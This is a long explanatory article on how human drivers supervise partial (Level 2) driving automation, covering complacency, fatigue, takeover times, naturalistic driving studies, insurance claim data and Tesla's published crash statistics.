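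In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Practicing with a machine that works gives people more of the experience that made them complacent.

Practice with automation failures is more promising. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly, though still not thoroughly enough. A plant or an airline can schedule such training, but a car buyer usually gets a manual and perhaps a short demonstration by the dealer.

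Daydreaming may be a separate problem from complacency. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports an experiment at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, in which 16 volunteers supervised automation of varying reliability. The researchers expected more reliable automation to cause more mind wandering by making people complacent, but mind wandering did not depend on reliability. An experiment this small can easily miss a modest effect. If the result holds, though, making drivers suspicious of the car would not stop their thoughts from drifting.

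### Can it be right to look away?

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove anyone was complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes their complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect a signal. They reasoned that someone with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so the best policy is to look at each as often as its behavior and importance warrant. That means looking rarely at a machine that rarely fails, so even a person who follows the best policy will miss some failures.

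Suppose that a failure shows on a display for two seconds and the best schedule allows a brief look every ten seconds. If the failure can begin at any moment, someone who follows the schedule perfectly will catch it one time in five. An experimenter who counted only misses would record an 80% miss rate for a person who had made no mistake.

To demonstrate complacency, researchers must know how often people should look and show that they look less often than that. SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, explains that this rate is hard to define rigorously. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to define it for a flight simulation with one automated task. In its model, the best way to divide looks among tasks does not depend on how reliable the automation is. In earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored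 less efficiently than the model recommends, which is consistent with complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

Recording where people look could settle the dispute, but counting the failures they miss can't. An experimenter would track people's eyes, fix the failure rate, and tell them the penalty for missing a failure and the reward for their other tasks. From these, the experimenter could calculate how often they should check the machine. People who check less often than that, and continue to do so when the penalty rises, are complacent. Those who check as often as they should can still be unlucky and miss failures that happen between checks.

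Defenders of the concept have accepted part of the objection. Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency as a matter of where people direct their attention, not a character flaw, and agreed that the concept needs a standard of adequate monitoring. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than some norm and performing worse as a result. Bahner's experiment also had a standard. Her participants could call up the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, so the researchers knew how much checking was enough, and participants did less.

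The 1993 results also fit poorly with optimal sampling. Volunteers whose routine always caught 56.25% of malfunctions had more reason to look than volunteers whose routine alternated between that level and a better one, because they had more failures to find. Yet their detection rate must have been well below the alternating group's 82%, since the two constant conditions averaged 33%.

For cars, the objection is more useful as a warning to investigators than as a defense of drivers. The NTSB inferred overreliance at Delray Beach mostly from the driver's failure to react, which is the reasoning Moray and Inagaki criticized. The gaze record from San Antonio is stronger evidence, because it is hard to think of a sensible way to divide attention that gives the road only one second in five at 75 mph, when missing a hazard can kill someone. Looking often enough may still not prevent a crash, because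 drivers sometimes react too late even with their eyes on the road.

### Passive fatigue and sleep

Researchers distinguish active fatigue, which comes from prolonged effort, from passive fatigue, which comes from having too little to do. In 2013, Dyani Saxby and colleagues compared them in two simulator studies of students. They induced active fatigue with gusts of wind that kept the students busy at the wheel, and passive fatigue with full automation. The students under automation became much less engaged in the task. In the second study, of 168 participants, passive fatigue slowed braking and steering in a sudden emergency, but active fatigue did not.

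Automation can also make drivers drowsy. In *Asleep at the Automated Wheel* (2019), Tobias Vogelpohl and colleagues studied 60 people who drove a simulator for an hour, either by hand or with automation that would ask them to take over when necessary. Drivers with automation showed facial signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes, and several closed their eyes for long periods. Manual drivers showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and then only after about 40 minutes. Because the automated group did not have to watch the road, the result may exaggerate how drowsy supervising drivers become.

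Christer Ahlström and colleagues avoided that problem in a study published in 2021. In it, 89 people drove on a Swedish motorway, either by hand or with Level 2 automation. They drove either by day after a full night's sleep or at night when short of sleep. The automation made drivers slightly sleepier by their own ratings and by measures such as blink duration and heart rate. Lack of sleep at night had a much larger effect, and by day the automation made little or no difference. These results suggest that automation mostly makes already sleepy drivers sleepier. A real motorway is also less monotonous and more dangerous than a simulator, which may explain part of the contrast with Vogelpohl's results.

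Microsleeps, brief episodes of sleep in the middle of a task, are dangerous at highway speed. Momentary lapses of responsiveness, including microsleeps, typically last between half a second and 15 seconds, and a car at 70 mph travels about 470 meters in 15 seconds. Buckley (2016) counted microsleeps during a simple tracking task and a more complex one. The typical participant had none in either task, but one person had 18 during the simple task, while nobody had more than one during the complex task. Microsleeps became more frequent with time only in the simple task.

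Buckley also found that the complex task caused more lapses of attention in people who were awake. A secondary activity that keeps a driver awake may therefore take attention away from the road. Sleepiness also doesn't depend on what drivers believe about their cars, since someone who knows every limit of the automation can still nod off.

### Trust, experience and product names

Trouble-free driving builds trust, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. After a stretch with no failures, a standard statistical rule lets one be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below three per stretch of that length. The San Antonio driver had covered nearly 12,000 miles in his Ford. Even if he had used BlueCruise for all of them without a failure, he could have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 4,000 miles. Fatal crashes in ordinary driving are tens of millions of miles apart,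 so no private owner can learn from experience whether a system is safe enough to leave unwatched.

Professionals have the same difficulty. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, notes that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of failure.

Drivers also form expectations before they have used a system, partly from its name. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on five Level 2 systems, giving them the systems' names but not the carmakers'. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPILOT Assist". Six percent thought a nap would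 be acceptable with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. Most respondents did not own a car with one of these systems, so the survey measured the impression a name makes on people who know little else about the system.

The pattern was different among owners. In 2022 IIHS published a survey that asked about 600 regular users of three systems whether they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Fifty-three percent of Super Cruise users said they were, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. Autopilot should have come first if names were decisive. Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways, and this may have shaped its owners' ideas about who was driving more than its name did. But the survey can't separate the effect of the system from differences between the people who buy Cadillacs, Teslas and Nissans,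 and it didn't measure whether drivers who said they were comfortable actually treated their cars as self-driving.

How a system responds to steering may matter too. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports on a separate survey of 1,260 owners who regularly use partial automation. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and BlueCruise stay on when the driver nudges the wheel, while Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centering the car. If a system cuts out whenever drivers touch the wheel, they may learn to leave it alone. But drivers can still be inattentive when a system stays on, as BlueCruise was in use in both the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes.

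## Why can a driver who is watching the road still react too late?

When a stopped car appears ahead, a person driving by hand brakes, but a driver supervising automation must also judge whether the system will brake. Usually it will, and a driver who intervened every time a slower vehicle appeared would get little use out of the system. But at highway speed the driver may have only a few seconds to react, and waiting to see whether the system brakes uses up some of that time.

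To prevent a crash, the supervising driver has to notice the hazard, realize that the car will not handle it, decide whether to brake or steer, and carry out the maneuver. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have handed control to a machine often do this more slowly or less well than people who kept control.

Drivers can fail to notice a hazard they are looking at, with or without automation. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) describes "looked but failed to see" errors, in which drivers at a junction look toward an approaching motorcycle and pull out in front of it anyway. Only drivers using automation must also realize that the car will not act.

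### Crashing into an obstacle in plain view

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this step on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. For half an hour, each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car almost without fault at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). Then the car ahead swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable dummy car or a full garbage bag. Drivers could have glimpsed the obstacle earlier from a curve, but the car ahead then hid it until they were about three seconds away.

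Thirty of the drivers got only brief instructions. The researchers told them that the car was designed to drive itself the whole way but that they should supervise it, and didn't remind them if they looked away. More than a third of them took their eyes off the road for over eight seconds at a stretch, one for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The researchers had programmed this group's car to brake by itself, and only one driver steered before it braked.

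For the other 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one of them, or 28%, hit the obstacle.

| Instructions | Reminders during the drive | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| 30-minute class | Eyes on the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| 30-minute class | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

Drivers who got reminders did watch the road more. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, their eyes were on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for drivers who got none. The class covered almost exactly the situation that followed, including a video about a car failing to detect an obstacle, but 16 of the 60 people who took it still crashed. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the class or from holding the wheel, but neither came close to preventing the crashes.

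Victor and colleagues call the cause an expectation mismatch, meaning that the driver expects the car to act when it won't. Most of the drivers who crashed said in interviews that they had trusted the car or had realized too late that they had to act. One had been about to steer but held back, thinking the car would go around the bag. The researchers compare this to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other.

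Experiencing a mistake by the car did not reliably correct drivers' expectations of it. Halfway through the drive, the 16 drivers who had read the manual felt the car drift into the next lane. Six did nothing, and five of the 16 hit the garbage bag 15 minutes later.

The 28% figure should not be applied to public roads. Nobody in the study drove the same course by hand, so the study doesn't show how many drivers would have hit the obstacle without automation. The obstacles were soft, a safety driver sat in the back, and some drivers who crashed said that hitting the target in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who hit the bag after reading the manual deliberately chose not to intervene. Drivers on a real highway have much more reason to act, but they may have built up trust over months of trouble-free driving instead of 30 minutes.

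Expectation was also only part of the explanation. Of the 16 people who crashed after taking the class, 38% glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. Some of the drivers who crashed also said they had not noticed the obstacle from the curve, although video showed them looking at the road ahead when it was visible. Drivers who expected the car to cope also seem to have looked at the road less.

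### Where the time went

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) went back to the videos of the same 76 drivers and noted when each first looked surprised, touched the wheel and began to steer. They then compared drivers who said afterwards that they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle with those who said they had not.

| Median time before reaching the obstacle | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
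|---|---|---|
| Looked surprised | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Put hands on the wheel (if not already there) | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Began to steer | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

Both groups noticed something odd at about the same time, but the trusting drivers steered 0.8 seconds later than the other group. The car covered about 16 meters in that time. This suggests that automation slows the second step, realizing that the car will not act, more than any other step.

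A comparison of the two obstacles supports this. Among drivers who had taken the class, those who met the dummy car looked surprised two seconds earlier than those who met the garbage bag, probably because the car is bigger. But they did not steer significantly earlier, so they apparently spent most of the extra time waiting.

All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, but so were 25 drivers who didn't crash. Within this group, the drivers who crashed tended to look surprised later than those who didn't, though the difference could be chance. The trust ratings are also less reliable because drivers gave them after the event. Someone who has just hit a dummy car without trying to avoid it may say "I trusted the car" because it is the easiest explanation.

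Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that trust in the automation could cause the delay. In their explanation, drivers act when an obstacle grows in their field of view more than they expected, and those who expect the automation to brake tolerate more growth before acting. They cite an experiment in which adaptive cruise control failed, without alerting the driver, when the vehicle ahead braked. Drivers who had been using it braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic.

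These results fit poorly with a common definition, which Pipkorn and colleagues also cite. It describes people as "on the loop" if they monitor the driving without physically controlling the car, and as out of the loop if they don't monitor it. By that definition, most of the drivers who crashed were on the loop, since their eyes were on the road. But they lacked the information they needed, because they had lost track of what the car was going to do.

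### Awareness after a failure

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how people choose a response, separately from steering and braking. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, and then had the system fail. People decided more slowly after the failure, and the slowdown was associated with low situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what it means). How much control people had kept while the system was working made a considerable difference.

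The researchers thought people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from active to passive processing. Choosing among several routes requires a person to work out what the information means. Someone can follow a recommendation without doing this, but then has to start from the beginning when the recommendations stop. Participants did not report a lower workload with more automation, so they probably did not lose awareness just because they had less to do.

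In a car, the equivalent is knowing whether the next lane is free. A person who has just been steering through traffic often knows this already, but a supervising driver may have to check, leaving less of the same few seconds to react.

### How long does a takeover take?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. It defined takeover time as the time from a warning or critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

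Takeover times vary widely partly because drivers take longer when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 25 studies, in which drivers who had three seconds to take over did so in 1.14 seconds on average, while drivers who had seven seconds took 3.04. Drivers with more time can check their mirrors and adjust their position first, so they may be slow because they are being careful.

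Other comparisons within studies are more useful for judging a supervising driver. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time. Closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested this. People were a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Most of the studies tested each participant under several conditions, which gave them practice that a car owner doesn't get before the first serious failure.

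Most of these figures also describe an easier task than the one a Level 2 driver faces. When a Level 2 car fails silently, the driver has to notice the need to take over without a warning. For 486 of the 520 averages, the car warned the driver to take over, and only 62 of the averages came from Level 2 automation. When the same study tested takeovers with and without a warning, drivers took over 0.58 seconds sooner with the warning.

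The Level 2 averages were shorter, at 2.14 seconds compared with 2.80 for higher levels. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because the Level 2 studies used more urgent situations and fewer distracting tasks. The difference doesn't mean that Level 2 drivers are better prepared.

Average takeover times have a more serious flaw, which is that they leave out drivers who never react, since those drivers have no takeover time. On the Swedish test track, ten of the 21 drivers who crashed neither steered nor braked, so an average would have excluded nearly half of the crashes. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, including those who are asleep, and an average is little help in understanding them.

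Researchers have also studied silent failures, but often with drivers who expect them. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), George and colleagues had drivers supervise automation in a simulator for about 15 seconds at a time with their hands resting on the wheel. Each driver had eight automated trials, all with a failure, and was told in advance that the system might misdetect objects and cause a collision. Such experiments can show how people respond when they are ready to intervene, but not how long an unsuspecting driver takes.

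### What two more seconds cost

Suppose a car is traveling at 33 meters per second, about 75 mph, when a stopped vehicle comes into view. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the car covers 33 × 1.5 = 49.5 meters before it begins to slow. If it then brakes at 7 meters per second squared, which is hard braking, it needs another 33² / (2 × 7) = 78 meters. It stops after about 127 meters. (The 107 meters given earlier for the San Antonio crash assume even harder braking.)

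If the driver waits two more seconds for the car to brake, the car travels another 66 meters. The table shows what happens when the stopped vehicle is 127 meters away, including an intermediate case close to the average takeover time.

| Time before braking | Total stopping distance | Speed on reaching the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 127 m | 0 |
| 2.7 s | 167 m | 53 mph |
| 3.5 s | 193 m | 68 mph |

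A driver who brakes just as hard as one who stops in time, but two seconds later, slows only from 75 mph to 68 before reaching the vehicle. The car covers most of the available distance at full speed, which leaves only 12 meters for braking.

A cut-out like the one on the test track is harder still. If it reveals the obstacle three seconds ahead, the driver has 99 meters at this speed. Even a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds but only brakes would hit the obstacle at about 45 mph. To avoid the crash, the driver would have to steer into a free lane, and would have to know that it is free.

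A quick swerve can also be unsafe, as the Hyundai's loss of control in Philadelphia showed. Several studies cited by Zhang and colleagues found that people with little time or a high mental workload responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note that people in simulator studies drove worse and made more aggressive avoidance maneuvers after a period of automation, and that longer periods seem to make this worse. They add that nobody knew how far this applied to real driving. Researchers also measure takeover quality in so many ways that their results are hard to combine.

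Even after a driver starts to steer, the automation can keep the car from going where the driver wants. Drivers in the simulator study by George and colleagues complained that the automation resisted their steering. In one version, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel throughout. In the other, the driver got full control by pushing hard enough, but the automation gradually took over again if the driver eased off for more than a second. These designs were deliberately simple, and current cars may do better.

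### Does more automation make recovery worse?

If passive watching harms recovery, people should recover less well as the machine does more of the work. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments from aviation, process control and other fields. They ranked the systems in each experiment by "degree of automation". A system ranks higher if it does more of the work at a given stage or takes on later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

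They then calculated rank correlations between the degree of automation and people's performance. A correlation of 1 would mean performance always improved with more automation, and −1 would mean it always got worse. The average was 0.51 for routine operation and −0.34 for taking over after the automation broke down. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, with a correlation of −0.29. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, comparing more automation to a taller tree, which falls harder.

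The damage appeared to be greatest when a system moved from interpreting information to choosing actions. In experiments that crossed this line, the correlation for recovery was −0.90, though that figure seems to come from only two experiments. Level 2 automation goes further, since it both chooses the steering and braking and carries them out.

Despite the overall pattern, results varied considerably across the 18 experiments. In one of them, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), awareness rose with more automation and recovery showed almost no relation to it. Most participants across the experiments were students. The meta-analysis counted only whether differences were statistically significant, so it doesn't show how much worse recovery became.

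Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among professionals. Expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator used computerized procedures with four degrees of automation, including fully manual. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the problem no worse and had better measured awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". In a response to the researcher David Kaber, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so laboratory results can't predict how people will perform in a plant.

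Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended their model in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their best objection is that a plant valve failed while the automated procedures kept working, and working automation would naturally help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also objected that the awareness test covered which readings mattered but not their current values. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and the study did not measure routine performance. Operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, a result Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted.

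In defending their work, Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis included few studies of real operators in complex settings, and they left open whether the effect occurs there. Their objection about the valve applies strongly to cars, because in a silent failure the automation itself fails, and the nuclear experiment did not test that. A plant crew also has training, colleagues and usually more than three seconds to respond, so even a clear result in the operators' favor would be weak evidence about a driver alone on a highway.

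## What do drivers do after weeks of use, and do they crash less?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few minutes to two hours, but owners use partial automation for months or years. To study more ordinary use, researchers have lent people cars fitted with cameras for several weeks of normal commuting and compared what they did with the automation on and off. The drivers knew about the cameras, so they may have behaved better than they would in their own cars.

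### A month with a borrowed Volvo

*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) describes an early study of this kind, which IIHS ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Twenty volunteers each drove a borrowed car for a month. Ten had a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control alone, and ten had a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. At first, the automation made little or no difference to how often they fiddled with electronics or let go of the wheel. After a month, they did these things much more often with automation than without it, especially in the Volvo.

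IIHS later found errors in how its analysts had coded the Volvo video. It recoded the footage and dropped the Range Rover data, so the corrected result is based on ten drivers. IIHS now says these drivers were more than three times as likely to disengage from driving after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) gives the percentages behind these multiples. The ten drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the next two. In this later analysis, the odds of having both hands off the wheel rose nearly tenfold over the month. The factor of 17 comes from comparing Pilot Assist with manual driving in the last two weeks.

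Reagan and colleagues added 19 drivers, for 29 in all. Volvo updated the cars' software twice during the study, so the researchers analyzed three groups. The table shows the share of highway time that drivers spent on activities needing hands and eyes, such as using a phone, eating, grooming or pressing buttons.

| Drivers | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
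|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Between the updates (10) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After both updates (9) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The 20 drivers in the first two groups started out less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, and ended up more distracted with it. The nine in the third group were distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the start, and no other group exceeded 30%. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes all three groups as more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, which is true of the last two weeks but not of the whole month. Over the month, weighted by hours driven, the first two groups were each distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist, compared with 14% and 12% without it.

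Some of these percentages come from very little driving. The ten people who drove between the updates used Pilot Assist for a combined 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so their 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction. Nearly all of it was eating, grooming and handling objects, and a few long episodes could account for it. The evidence from the last nine drivers is firmer because they used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours. Most of their distraction involved phones and the car's own controls.

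It is unclear why the last group differed. Its members had newer software, and the researchers had recruited them partly because they drove many highway miles. Their training had also stressed the benefits of the automation, while the earlier drivers' training had stressed its limits. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may lead drivers to become distracted sooner.

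*Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026), a broader analysis of four sets of recordings from everyday driving, found a similar pattern. Drivers took up other tasks more often, and spent a larger share of their time on them, when Level 2 automation was on than when it was installed but switched off. This comparison can't show that the automation caused the distraction, because some drivers may switch it on when they want to use their phones.

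### Learning to satisfy the reminders

In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles.

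Drivers responded to 98% of warnings at the first stage, a silent message asking them to turn the wheel slightly. Between the first week and the fourth, these brief warnings rose from an estimated 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while warnings that escalated to sounds or later stages fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Sixteen warnings ended with the car slowing down and locking the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip, and one person accounted for 12 of those.

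The drivers had learned how long they could go before the car reacted and what response it required. They answered the brief warnings about 0.4 seconds sooner in the fourth week than in the first, but in the seconds around those warnings, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. They also looked away from the road more and did more things unrelated to driving.

A count of warnings is still a poor measure of inattention, because in about half of the brief warnings the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough. The researchers coded the video only around warnings, so their results don't show how attentive the drivers were between warnings, or whether they would have been more attentive driving by hand.

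### Drivers who stayed alert

Two other studies give a more favorable picture. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research charity of the American motoring association AAA, funded the first, *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, by Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023). The researchers tested 30 people new to automation (the number comes from AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time*) on two stretches of highway, one easier than the other. The participants then took the car home for six to eight weeks and came back to repeat the test.

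In the first test, drivers seemed to pay more attention to the road with automation than without it. By the second, their attention with automation had dropped on the easier stretch of road. The researchers inferred attention from a detection response task, which measures how quickly people react to an extra signal while driving. Slower reactions suggest that driving is taking up more mental capacity, so the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety describes the first result as a higher workload. But someone trying to understand an unfamiliar system can have a high workload without watching the road any better. Recordings of brain activity showed no loss of attention with automation.

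During the weeks at home, the drivers used automation more than 70% of the time, but they used it less when the driving was demanding. They did more unrelated tasks while driving as the weeks passed. Strayer and colleagues doubt that overreliance was the cause, because the increase did not depend on whether the automation was on. The drivers may have got used to the car or the cameras.

In the other favorable study, from 2019, Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reviewed thousands of cases in which Tesla owners took back control from Autopilot in their own cars. They concluded that the owners had kept "functional vigilance", meaning that they still noticed and handled situations the car could not handle. But a review of takeovers leaves out any hazard that the driver never noticed.

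The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) announces a much larger study, now under way, of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. The study will compare distraction and drowsiness with Level 2 automation on and off, and examine whether drivers switch it on because they are tired or want to do something else. The announcement includes no results.

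### How both pictures can be true

The studies' results are more consistent when compared by how long drivers had used the automation. New users in the AAA study and the first 20 Volvo drivers were careful at first and relaxed later. The last Volvo group, however, was distracted from the beginning.

The IIHS and Fridman studies also measured different things. A driver who eats a sandwich on an empty road and looks up when a truck starts to merge counts as distracted under IIHS's measure and as vigilant under Fridman's. If drivers limit their distractions to easy stretches, measured distraction and vigilance can both rise. The drivers in the AAA study did something similar when they used automation less in demanding conditions.

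This strategy works for hazards that give some notice, such as roadworks or heavy traffic, but fails when a car is stopped on a clear road at night, because the road looks easy until the last few seconds. A month of commuting will rarely include such an event. Teslas driven by hand have a crash serious enough to deploy an airbag about once every two million miles, so the 12,161 Autopilot miles in the study by Mueller and colleagues were too few to show whether the drivers' habits were dangerous.

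Drivers who look away from the road more often while using automation may be more likely to crash. According to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026), looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. But the automation keeps the car in its lane and at a steady distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver looks away, which could make up for some or all of the added risk. We need crash data to know which effect is larger.

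### What insurance claims show

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organization of IIHS, compares insurance claims for similar cars with and without a feature. An early HLDI study of the Nissan Rogue linked the partial automation system ProPILOT Assist to 1% fewer collision claims and 12% fewer claims for damage to other people's property (Insurance-Canada.ca, 2020). The study covered just under 9,000 insured vehicle years (one car insured for one year), too few to rule out chance. In a bulletin on ProPILOT, HLDI warned that crediting lane centering with the lower losses "may be premature", because related lane-keeping features had not consistently reduced losses.

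The caution was justified, as IIHS found little evidence of a benefit from partial automation in studies of Nissans and BMWs. In a study of Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, claims for damage to other vehicles were 8% lower for cars with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but IIHS reports no further benefit from adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) examined rear-end and lane-departure crashes, which partial automation ought to prevent, in Rogues and in BMWs from 2013 to 2017. IIHS's head of vehicle research, Jessica Jermakian, still saw no benefit in 2026, according to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*.

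These studies could easily miss a real effect. Insurers know whether a car has partial automation but usually not whether it was on. If automation halved the crashes that would otherwise happen while it was on, and those were a tenth of a car's crashes, total crashes would fall by only 5%. A harmful effect of the same size would be just as hard to see. The studies also include no car newer than model year 2019, and later systems steer better and monitor drivers more closely.

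### Tesla's figures

Tesla can avoid the first of these problems because its cars record whether the automation was on. Its strongest evidence concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that works on city streets as well as highways. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the company's figures from October 2026, which cover the previous 12 months in North America. In that time, cars using FSD traveled 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 major collisions, which Tesla defines as ones that deploy an airbag or another single-use restraint.

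| How the car was driven | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 6.0 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.0 million |
| Tesla from before 2014, without those features | 0.85 million |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 0.66 million |

Teslas driven by hand are a much better comparison for FSD than the US average, although the ninefold difference from that average makes the headlines. Both groups of Teslas have automatic emergency braking, and the same sensors record their collisions. Tesla counts every collision regardless of fault. It also counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before it, which includes crashes where the driver took over at the last moment.

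Part of the threefold gap comes from where people use FSD, since highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, reports highways and city streets separately. It covers North America from January to October 2025, and Tesla says it audited the data over several months with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

| Type of road | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | By hand, with active safety features | Difference |
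|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial road | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector road | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

Cars on FSD had 382 major collisions, compared with the roughly 752 they would have had at the rate for manual driving on each type of road. Adjusting for road type therefore reduces FSD's advantage in these data from a factor of about 2.5 to 2, and on highways alone the factor is 1.8.

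European data favor FSD even more. Between April and July 2026, drivers in five countries covered 26.0 million highway miles on FSD without a collision, according to EVWire (2026). Manually driven Teslas had 88 collisions in 266.8 million highway miles. At that rate, we would expect between eight and nine collisions in the FSD miles, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 5,000. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, but differences in drivers or conditions still could.

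Tesla also argues that its drivers stay alert. Its cameras detected 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 highway miles with FSD and 1.34 without. Only 0.57% of the highway lane changes that FSD made came within seven seconds of a request to look at the road. But drivers can look away in glances too short to trigger a request, as the San Antonio crash showed, and the lane-change figure does not count those glances. The fatigue comparison does not account for time of day, and Strayer and colleagues found no difference in fatigue between automated and manual driving.

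Other carmakers publish less. General Motors reports no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise, but that count excludes crashes in which someone else was at fault.

### Why the gap may not be FSD's doing

Tesla says its road-by-road comparison leaves out traffic, weather, time of day and the difficulty of the situation. It describes the results as observational associations rather than estimates of cause and effect.

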